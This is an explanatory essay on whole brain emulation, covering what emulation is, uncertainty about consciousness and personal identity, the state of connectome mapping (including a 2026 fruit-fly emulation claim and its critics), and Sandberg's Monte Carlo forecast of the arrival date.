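# Whole brain emulation: forecasting and deciding when consciousness and personal identity are uncertain

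## What whole brain emulation is and what is not known about it

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a possible future technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Popular writing usually calls it mind uploading. An emulation is one running instance of such a model, and a single scan could supply many of them. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. The most advanced models are of a roundworm, larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and even these leave out much of the biology. Engineers can say what would count as progress, but nobody knows whether a finished emulation would have experiences, or whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned. Some people are already making choices that depend on the answers.

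### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run programs written for an old one by reproducing in software what the old machine's processor and memory did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the term to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction.

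The distinction has a simple formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I(t) what comes in through the senses, and O(t) what goes out to the muscles. Then

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that takes the brain from one moment to the next. A model with its own state X and its own rule h simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it yields the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, h turns out to be the same rule as f once one pairs each state of the model with a state of the brain.

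Requiring an emulation to match a brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the brain. Since brains are noisy anyway, a softer standard could require only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard will say things the person might well have said, but it will not predict exactly what they would have said at a given moment.

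Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

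A team could probably build an emulation without first understanding the mind or why the brain's arrangement produces thought. It would need an inventory of the brain's parts, the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and enough neuroscience to know which parts matter. The team could therefore succeed completely without learning anything more about how brains give rise to consciousness.

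### From a brain to a running model

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, translate the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer. Current methods of mapping a brain down to its synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other, destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. They then use the images to reconstruct a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

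A dead brain may still hold what matters about a person, and part of the evidence comes from surgery. *Structural brain preservation* cites deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, an operation on a chilled patient during which the brain's electrical activity stops for a time, without major effects on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory probably depends on temporary states of the cells, so an emulation might well lack memories of the last minutes before the scan. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on which brain structures store long-term memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses mainly store them, but there was no consensus on which specific features are critical.

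In translation, software first aligns the images, traces each neuron through them, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types, while people correct its mistakes. Estimating how each piece behaves is harder. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how excitable a neuron is or how strongly a synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording activity in living brains as a separate capability from mapping structure. Because nobody expects to record every neuron in a living mammal soon, they propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then applying what they learn to larger brains.

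The modellers then choose equations for the neurons and synapses. They may treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or they may model its ion channels. Synapses may have fixed strengths or change with use, and a model with fixed strengths could hardly form new lasting memories.

Running the model takes processors, a great deal of memory and fast links between the two. It also takes a virtual or robotic body and surroundings for it, because a brain responds to signals from the eyes, skin and hormones and sends commands to move the body. Researchers can then check the model against the animal's behaviour and against recordings they did not use to fit it. Where the model does not match, they learn what to measure next.

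The procedure described so far is destructive scan-and-copy. In a nondestructive version, the brain would survive, leaving two candidates for being the original person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, saw no technology for this on the horizon. The physical obstacle is that water diffuses in living tissue, which limits magnetic resonance imaging to details of several thousandths of a millimetre, while the thinnest nerve fibres are around a hundred times finer.

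Gradual replacement is a different route. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, and the process repeats until no biological neuron is left. The brain keeps working throughout. This would be harder to engineer than slicing a dead brain, since the devices must measure a living organ and fit into it at the same time. It attracts interest mainly because many people expect that they would survive a gradual change but not a scan. Wiley and Koene (2015) reject that intuition in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* and point out that the disagreement persists even if both procedures work perfectly.

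### Three questions about one woman

Suppose a woman called Ruth agrees to a destructive scan. Later, her emulation wakes in a virtual room, gives Ruth's name, asks about Ruth's daughter and says, "I'm fine." An onlooker might still doubt three things.

One question is whether the model works (call this F), meaning whether it reproduces the causal workings of Ruth's brain well enough to behave as she would. Her brother can test this by asking it about a summer that neither he nor Ruth ever wrote about. Technicians can compare the model's activity with recordings made during Ruth's lifetime, and check over some weeks whether it learns and forgets as a person does.

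Another question is whether anyone is experiencing anything (C). The emulation's remark that she is fine helps very little here. If F is true, the emulation says it because Ruth would have said it, and would say it with or without any experience. The remark is about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change the view of anyone who already accepts F. Chalmers notes that there is no "consciousness meter" to consult instead. Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, will expect Ruth's emulation to be conscious. Those who think that consciousness is essentially biological will deny it. Perhaps a thing without experience could never talk like Ruth. That would be a reason to doubt F, because it would mean that experience does something in the brain that no unconscious program could reproduce.

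The remaining doubt is whether the emulation, even if conscious, is Ruth (I). Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same organisation and the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so having the same organisation is not enough to be the same person. The emulation's belief that it is Ruth is not evidence that it is, because a mere replica would have the same memories and believe this just as sincerely. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, sets out the doubts in this same order and observes that a favourable answer to one does not guarantee a favourable answer to the next.

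The three fit together in one formula:

P(F and C and I) = P(F) × P(C given F) × P(I given F and C).

P stands for a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three propositions, whether or not they are independent. As an invented example, someone whose credences are 0.5 in F, 0.6 in C given F, and 0.4 in I given both should have a credence of 0.12 that Ruth will wake up as a conscious emulation. The credence in C given F assumes that F is true, so lowering it because scans may be too coarse counts that worry twice, since the worry already lowers the credence in F.

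If the engineering is certain to succeed, F is 1 and the product rises to 0.24. Further evidence that the model works cannot raise it above that, because forecasters estimate F from engineering measures such as the cost of mapping a neuron, the number of cells a microscope can record at once and the amount of memory in a processor. A functionalist and a biological theorist can use the same data to agree on a date for the first emulation and still disagree as much as before about whether it will be conscious.

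The published forecasts are forecasts of F. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades off, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a similar range. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on timelines, leaves out moral status, that is, whether emulations would matter morally for their own sake. Leaving these questions out is reasonable, but a reader could mistake a forecast of "a human brain running on a computer" for a forecast that somebody will have survived. The forecasts may also use a weaker version of F than the formula does, because a model that behaved like a typical human being would count as a striking success even if it did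 not behave like Ruth.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) allows that two systems could behave alike and report the same things about themselves, yet differ in experience because their internal structure differs. It also allows that a model may have to reproduce the body and its surroundings. On this view, credence in C should depend on how the engineers achieved F, which a date alone does not show.

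### Which doubts an experiment could reduce

Uncertainty about F is mostly empirical, meaning that we lack facts that observation could supply. Researchers could train a snail, scan it, and test whether the emulated snail responds as the living one had learned to. Repeated failures at every level of detail would be strong evidence against F, and repeated successes in larger and larger animals would be evidence for it.

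C and I involve metaphysical uncertainty, which is doubt about what consciousness or personal identity consists in. This doubt can remain even when all the physical facts are known. Experiments can show which brain processes go with reported experience in people, but to apply such a finding to a computer, one must already have decided whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imagined emulated person, and argues that even with a far more advanced science of consciousness, it is hard to see how anyone could conclusively rule out the view that consciousness requires biology. Chalmers expects that people will stop doubting once their friends have had parts of their brains replaced and carry on as usual. He is probably right, but this is a prediction about what people will believe. Perhaps some discovery will change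 the question itself, as genetics did for fatherhood in an analogy of Kent's, but nobody knows what such a discovery would look like.

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct. Two people may agree that Ruth's emulation is conscious but disagree about whether it is wrong to pause her for a year without asking, or whether a second instance of her counts morally as much as a second person. Measurements cannot settle these disagreements, but they may show which ones will arise in practice.

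Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about which person you are. Suppose Ruth chooses a nondestructive scan and wakes in the dark, in either the real room or an exact virtual copy of it. She knows everything about the procedure, including that one Ruth is now in a hospital and another is running on a computer, but she does not know which one she is. A message from outside the room would help her find out in a way that more neuroscience would not.

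### Who has to decide before the facts are in

People commonly act on credences by using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its credence. Suppose a laboratory has a credence of 0.1 that its emulations are conscious and proposes to run a thousand of them through something painful. The expected number of sufferers is a hundred. But if the emulations are all alike, either all thousand suffer or none do, and how far an average should guide a decision when only those extremes are possible is open to dispute.

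People considering brain preservation face the nearest deadline. They hope that later technology will repair or emulate their brains. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, report that in every jurisdiction they know of, a team may begin only after a health professional has pronounced legal death, so the person has to make the arrangements well beforehand. They must choose between freezing methods alone and chemical fixation, which keeps the brain's structure very well but alters its molecules in ways that will be hard to undo. Someone who would welcome being emulated can accept those changes more easily than someone who thinks they would survive only if their original brain worked again. Chalmers adds that people must leave instructions about what to do with the brain as technology develops. If an illness destroys the brain slowly, patients and their families may also have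 to decide when to withdraw life support, without knowing how much loss is too much.

Researchers and funders mostly think about F. Asimov Press estimates that mapping the whole mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, and funders have to judge whether that is the best thing to pay for next. But one appeal of emulations is that doctors could test treatments on them before using them on living patients or animals, and this is harmless only if C is false. Anyone planning such trials therefore needs a view on C but not on I, because an emulated mouse's pain would matter just as much whether or not it was the same mouse as the original.

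Lawmakers will have to decide who owns Ruth's house and whether switching off her emulation is a killing. They can decide ownership by law, much as they do for other inheritances, without settling whether the emulation is Ruth, but no law can determine whether the emulation feels anything.

An emulation that does Ruth's job does it whether or not it is conscious, but laws and customs will depend on what people come to believe about C and I. Forecasters of wages or populations therefore need more than F. They have to predict those beliefs, even if nobody ever learns whether they are true.

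## Whether a brain can be emulated, and in how much detail

Every model of a brain leaves something out, so the credence in F depends on what a model can omit and still behave as the person would. Researchers don't expect to have to simulate every atom. They hope the brain has scale separation, meaning that what happens at some larger scale hardly depends on the details far below it.

### How far down a model has to go

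Sandberg and Bostrom give the computer as an example of scale separation, since an engineer can reproduce its logic bit by bit without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, because nobody can predict its large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow too. If the brain lacked it at every scale, a model at any practical resolution would go wrong because of what it left out, and emulation would be impossible.

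In some experiments, stimulating a single neuron influenced the subject's decision about what it had sensed. This counts against models that average over whole groups of neurons, but it does not show that single molecules matter. An emulation might be able to omit the chemistry of a synapse if a simple rule can replace it in describing the synapse's effect on signals. Or it might need to track the concentrations of molecules, but not individual molecules.

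The 2008 roadmap uses an eleven-level scale, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Each level from 4 to 10 includes what the previous level tracks and adds to it.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions as working units, and the links between them |
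| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation within parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
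| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarse models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, but that later ones could drop most of these once people understood the basics. Experiments have not settled the question since, and Zanichelli and colleagues still count it among the field's central unsolved problems.

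Models further down the table require less understanding of what the brain computes, but more data and computing power. A level 2 model needs little data, but its builders must understand what each region of the brain computes. A level 10 model relies on well-understood mechanics, but needs an enormous amount of data and computing power. At level 11, the computation may be impossible in principle.

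For emulation at roughly levels 4 and 5, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse neuron, modelled as either a single point or five connected compartments, needs 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They estimate about 10^14 operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole mouse brain. A single top graphics processor of 2025 could calculate that fast, but it held at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four to seven of them for memory. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the same report, gives the same memory for the mouse but 50 to 100 times as many operations. For a human brain, it gives about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes. The two editions differ too much for the exact figures to be reliable, but both suggest that memory and the links between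 processors are tighter limits than calculation speed.

### The ladder of success

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success, which I call rungs to distinguish them from the levels of detail.

Rungs 1 and 2 cover only data collection: a parts list (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that joins the two (2). On rung 3, the model produces basic activity of the right kind, such as deep sleep or waking. On rung 4, it shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and on rung 5, its activity resembles the scanned brain's more than any other brain's. A rung 6a emulation can fill a social role, such as a job, and in the limiting case people who knew the original could not tell the emulation's answers from the original's. Rung 6b is mind emulation, in which the model has the same kind of experiences as the original would have had. Rung 6c is personal identity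 emulation, in which the person scanned would be right to care about the emulation's future as their own.

Outside observers can use recordings, behaviour and the judgement of acquaintances to test everything up to 6a, but not 6b or 6c. In the terms used for Ruth, F lies around rungs 5 and 6a, C is 6b and I is 6c. Greater accuracy gets a team from 6a to 6b only if experience depends on the added detail, and no outward test would reveal that it did. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that even a part-for-part material copy of a brain might not achieve 6c.

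They do suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. Such success would persuade someone who had thought no computer could ever behave like a person, but not someone who already accepted F and doubted only C.

### What researchers have mapped, recorded and simulated

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a lower standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that meets this standard is a candidate for emulation, but meeting it doesn't show that the model is accurate. None of the simulations they rated scored highly on all ten dimensions.

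| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Recorded at the level of single cells | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | About ten connectomes | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple responses, with a body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as control of the eyes |
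| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole female brain; whole male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million neurons in the cortex | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Very small regions, in patients | Human-scale networks, as tests of hardware |

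The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At the zebrafish price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. Asimov Press estimates $100 million, or about $1.40 a neuron, even though mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Such a steep fall is plausible because the latest software has cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Even at $1.40 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The images alone would fill one to three zettabytes (billion terabytes) before compression.

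A brain's activity is harder to record than its structure. Technicians can take as long as they need with a preserved brain, but a living one moves, tires and scatters light. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Very few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and without such data, many different settings of a model's parameters fit the evidence equally well.

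The first connectome of the worm C. elegans appeared in 1986, yet researchers still lack the measurements for a faithful model. OpenWorm, a collaborative simulation begun in 2011, had to borrow the properties of many ion channels from other species. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, but the networks predicted activity only about 20 seconds ahead. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what researchers would predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Experiments that disturb a nervous system, rather than only recording from it, offer the best hope of choosing between models that fit the same recordings.

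### The emulated fly of 2026

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

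The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon combined brain and body models that other groups had published. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simple spiking neurons, wired according to a fly connectome. Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses it to steer a simulated body with 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the two models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

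Feeding and grooming owe a good deal to the wiring. Shiu and colleagues had published the brain model in 2024, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little they adjusted it. They gave every neuron the same properties and took the strength of each connection from the connectome, multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. That such a crude model responds sensibly to sugar is real evidence that a connectome constrains behaviour. (Philip Shiu also worked on Eon's fly, holds equity in the company and is one of the authors of the 2025 report.)

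The walking is weaker evidence because it comes from controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the controllers. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons. The model's visual activity had little effect on what the fly did, and hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raised the questions of how the brain model could control a body without anything like a spinal cord, and whether it showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

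Neuroscientists at the University of Washington answered the claim with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through an artificial network and trained that network until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so lifelike walking did not prove that the body had the right brain. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found the demonstration incomplete, because worms also move rhythmically and their wiring might have helped. To find out, the team would have had to replace the connectome with a shuffled or random one and see whether the fly still walked. The same control would test any claim of this kind, including Eon's.

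A newer connectome of a male fly, from the Janelia research campus with help from Google, includes the nerve cord that links brain and body, which is part of what the critics said was missing. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the connectome has more than 166,000 neurons and that programmers quickly connected it to video games. Mineault examined several of these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

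### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that even a perfect connectome would leave out much of what makes a mind. A wiring diagram does not include hormones or the many chemicals that modulate neurons, such as serotonin and dopamine. These substances can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the worm, such modulation can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without altering the connectome. So two brains with the same wiring could differ in mood, energy and character.

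Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation can accept that consciousness depends on our particular biology, in which case no program will reproduce it. Or they can remain functionalists and place the relevant organisation below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Emulation would then require much more information, and would be infeasible if it required a copy of every molecule.

The roadmap already answers much of Mandelbaum's argument. Sandberg and Bostrom never claimed that wiring was enough, and most participants in their workshop expected emulation to require levels 4 to 6. Level 5 includes states of modulation, and level 6 includes concentrations of neurotransmitters. A concentration in one compartment of a cell is a single number, however many molecules it summarises. Mandelbaum's evidence is therefore strong against a bare connectome but much weaker against a level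 6 model. He also says that scientists must know more if emulation requires finer detail, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to need more data and computing power but less understanding of how the whole system works.

He also argues that emulations without feelings might lack desires, and that without desires they might lack beliefs and do nothing at all. But an emulation of Ruth that did nothing would fail to behave like Ruth. The objection is most useful when we separate two possibilities. Leaving out modulation lowers F if modulation matters to behaviour, and tests can expose the failure. But if biology matters only to experience, the emulation will still function, and the doubt concerns C.

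This objection still applies to present models. Neither Eon's fly nor the definition of a minimal brain emulation requires much modulation, and electron microscopes capture few of the molecules involved. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve fine detail, preserves labels on proteins and may supply some of the missing information. Until researchers can measure these molecules across a whole brain, success at mapping connectomes should raise the credence in F only modestly.

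### Setting fidelity by functional tests

If nobody knows which details matter, engineers could build models at different levels of detail and test which ones behave correctly. Linssen and Koene (2025), both from Carboncopies, propose defining fidelity by such tests in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Each design choice involves a tradeoff. For example, halving the time step of a simulation roughly doubles the computation, but too long a step can make neurons fire together when they should not. The tests would show whether the extra computation changes anything that matters.

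Some tests would compare the network's activity with a brain's, including firing rates, intervals between spikes and responses to a stimulus. Others would use standard psychological tasks, such as remembering a sequence or naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Personal tests would check for particular memories and professional skills. The aim is to match the original, so if Ruth was dyslexic, her emulation should be too.

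Linssen and Koene give no formula, but a simple one shows where the difficulty lies:

D = Σ wᵢ × |mᵢ − sᵢ| / σᵢ

Here sᵢ is Ruth's score on test i, mᵢ is her emulation's score, and σᵢ is how much Ruth's score varies from day to day. D is the total mismatch, so a lower D means higher fidelity. The weight wᵢ sets how much the test counts. Repeated testing can measure σᵢ, but no experiment can determine whether losing some childhood memories is worse than becoming slower at arithmetic. Linssen and Koene accept that people will weigh such losses differently, and that no standard set of tests or pass marks exists. They also expect uploading itself to change someone's personality, which is a reason to test soon after the procedure.

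They call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. A test can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. Their list of tests includes tasks from consciousness research, such as understanding scenes from a film, but these tasks cannot detect experience, and neither can the emulation's remark that she is fine.

### A typical brain and a particular one

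The step from rung 4 to rung 5 matters most to anyone who hopes to survive through emulation. A generic human emulation could learn, talk and work without being a copy of any particular person. Its builders could combine data from many people and fill gaps with averages. An emulation of Ruth needs the details that distinguish her brain from those averages. If most neuroscientists are right about where long-term memories are stored, many of these details are in the connections and strengths of her synapses.

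Small animals provide limited evidence about this step. Wiring is similar across flies and drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. The first worm connectome combined sections from five animals, and Eon's fly combined a brain map with a separately scanned body and controllers trained on walking flies. Neither is a copy of an individual animal or needed to be one for its purpose.

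Some errors would also matter more in emulating Ruth than in emulating a generic brain. A tracing program that misses a small share of synapses may leave a generic brain working normally, but in Ruth's case those synapses might have stored her memory of the summer her brother asks about. Rules for predicting function from structure, learned in small animals, carry a similar risk. They fill in missing measurements with typical values, so the emulation could behave like a healthy person but become less like Ruth. It might still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of rung 5, because a model can resemble Ruth's brain more than anyone else's and still have lost much of what she remembered.

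## How the arrival date is estimated

There are no earlier emulations to extrapolate from, so forecasters of the first human emulation either break the project into parts and guess when each will be ready, or ask people who know the field. A widely repeated date, 2064, comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014). Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, calculated it from what he called his own guesses. The forecast depends on a condition that later writers have sometimes left out.

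### Sandberg's model, step by step

A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Sandberg ran such a model 100,000 times.

Each run starts with R, the level of detail that an emulation needs. Sandberg centred this draw around detailed electrophysiology, level 5 of the eleven-level scale, with a spread of about one level. R determines how many parts the model brain has, n(R), and how many calculations a second each part takes, g(R). The computing power needed is then

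C = n(R) × g(R).

The next draw is B, the money a project can spend on computing, which lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so a project is as likely to have $1–10 million as $100 million to $1 billion.

The run then uses a hardware curve M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg drew a random sample, with repeats allowed, from historical data on the price of computing and fitted an S-shaped curve to it, which climbs steeply and later levels off. Each run uses a new sample, so its curve is slightly different. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. In some runs the curve levels off too low for the hardware ever to be ready.

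Sandberg estimated separate dates for scanning and neuroscience. He assumed that industrial-scale research on scanning whole brains would begin at a random point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then succeeds after a delay drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative draws turned positive. The delay for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same point but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters usually compare a project with similar ones from the past, but here nobody will know which past projects are similar until much of the work is done.

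An emulation arrives when all three are ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

In an invented run, research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 25, and hardware is ready in 2058. Scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, so the emulation arrives in 2058, when the last of the three is ready. Finishing the scanner ten years sooner would not change the arrival date. If a coarser model turned out to be enough, so that hardware was ready in 2035, the emulation would arrive in 2055 and neuroscience would be the bottleneck.

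### What the runs produced

In version 1.2 of the paper, a quarter of the runs that reach emulation do so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% do so before 2040. In 20% of all runs, hardware never becomes good enough. In the model, an emulation that needs more than about 10^27 million instructions a second, roughly the amount needed to track the brain's proteins, is unlikely ever to be feasible.

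Hardware is the last of the three to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which one arrives last affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and everyone will be waiting for cheaper computers. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when most people have stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, the first few people scanned might supply the templates for a great many emulations.

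Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing price data from versions 1.0 and 1.1. Changing this data alone changed the results substantially. The median moved five years earlier, to 2059, but 51% of runs never reached emulation.

### Hardware overshoot

Suppose that in the invented run with the coarser model, the price of computing halves every two years. Between 2035, when one emulation becomes affordable, and 2055, when neuroscience has advanced enough to build one, the price halves ten times. The budget that would have paid for one emulation in 2035 pays for about a thousand in 2055. This surplus of computing power is called hardware overshoot. The owner could also use it to run fewer emulations much faster than a living brain, up to the point where the work can no longer be divided among more processors.

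Sandberg measured overshoot as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first arrives, since an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price. When hardware is the bottleneck, overshoot must lie between 0.001 and 1, because the project has only just become able to afford a single emulation. In the other runs it can be much larger. The most typical results stay below 1,000, but the top 25% start at several billion and the top 10% at 10^16, which is more than a million emulations for every person alive.

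Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, and his own figures give a reason to doubt them. By 2100, the 90% range of his hardware curves runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. At the top of that range, one dollar would buy more computing than a few hundred kilograms of matter could do at the physical limit he cites, about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. He also left energy limits out of the arrival dates, although in some runs a single emulation would use more electricity than the whole world produced when he wrote.

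Forecasters on a public prediction site seem to expect much less. Beside its main question, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) shows a median estimate from 41 people that an hour of the first emulation's time will cost $7,620, far more than an hour of most human workers' time. The stated range, from $138 to $381,000, includes emulations that would be worth employing, but nothing close to billions of emulations for $1 million.

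### The price floor and the missing technologies

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the shape of the hardware curve in the earlier version of the paper. The curve is S-shaped, so the price of computing falls to a floor and stays there, and in that version it was already close to the floor by about 2040. In the runs that fail, growing a mind in a womb remains cheaper forever than running one on a manufactured machine. Hanson could believe that progress would slow, but not that it would stop so soon and leave machines so much more expensive than brains, which evolution has hardly optimised for cheap computing. He also pointed out that the budget range never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

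This is a good reason to distrust the 51%, and probably the 20% as well, but it doesn't show that the median date is too late. In an appendix to version 1.2, Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential that has no floor. Every run then succeeds eventually, but the median moves to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129. The exponential fits the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000, so the appendix both removes the floor and assumes slower progress. A curve with the recent pace and no floor would make hardware ready sooner, and the date would then depend on scanning and neuroscience. Larger budgets help only with hardware. If prices halve every two years, a budget a hundred times larger brings the hardware date forward by about 13 years.

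Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, raises the more general problem that most forecasts include only a fraction of the network of technologies that emulation depends on, and may omit the slowest. In Sandberg's formula, T is the latest of three dates. Adding a fourth can make T later but never earlier, so omitting a technology can bias a forecast only toward optimism. If three technologies each have a 90% chance of being ready by some year, independently of one another, the chance that all are ready is 73%. With ten technologies it is 35%. Real technologies tend to advance together, so the chance would fall less steeply, but it would still fall. Alstott also argues that researchers can use even rough forecasts to identify a likely bottleneck early enough to work on it.

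Sandberg's budget covers only computing, and he acknowledged that he had not estimated the cost of scanning. Even if scanning became as cheap as researchers hope to make it for mice, mapping a human brain would cost more than a hundred times his largest computing budget. In his model, a mapped human brain is ready for use about ten years after research starts, regardless of what the mapping costs.

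### From "if it ever arrives" to a probability

The 2064 median means that half of the successful runs have succeeded by then. To get the probability that an emulation exists by 2064, one has to multiply by the share of runs that succeed:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

Even this holds only inside the model. Sandberg assumed that a computer can reproduce what a brain does, that a scan can capture the details that matter, and that somebody can work out how to interpret it. He made no attempt to estimate how likely these assumptions are, and noted that they do not affect the date if emulation is possible. They do affect the probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that they are all true, a figure chosen here only as an illustration, should conclude that

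P(emulation by 2064) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The 0.6 should cover only doubts that the model leaves out. The worry that computers may never be fast enough is already in the 0.8.

Some writers skip these steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064" and credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap, but omits the condition. For anyone who accepts the illustrative 0.6, this makes the figure about twice as high as it should be.

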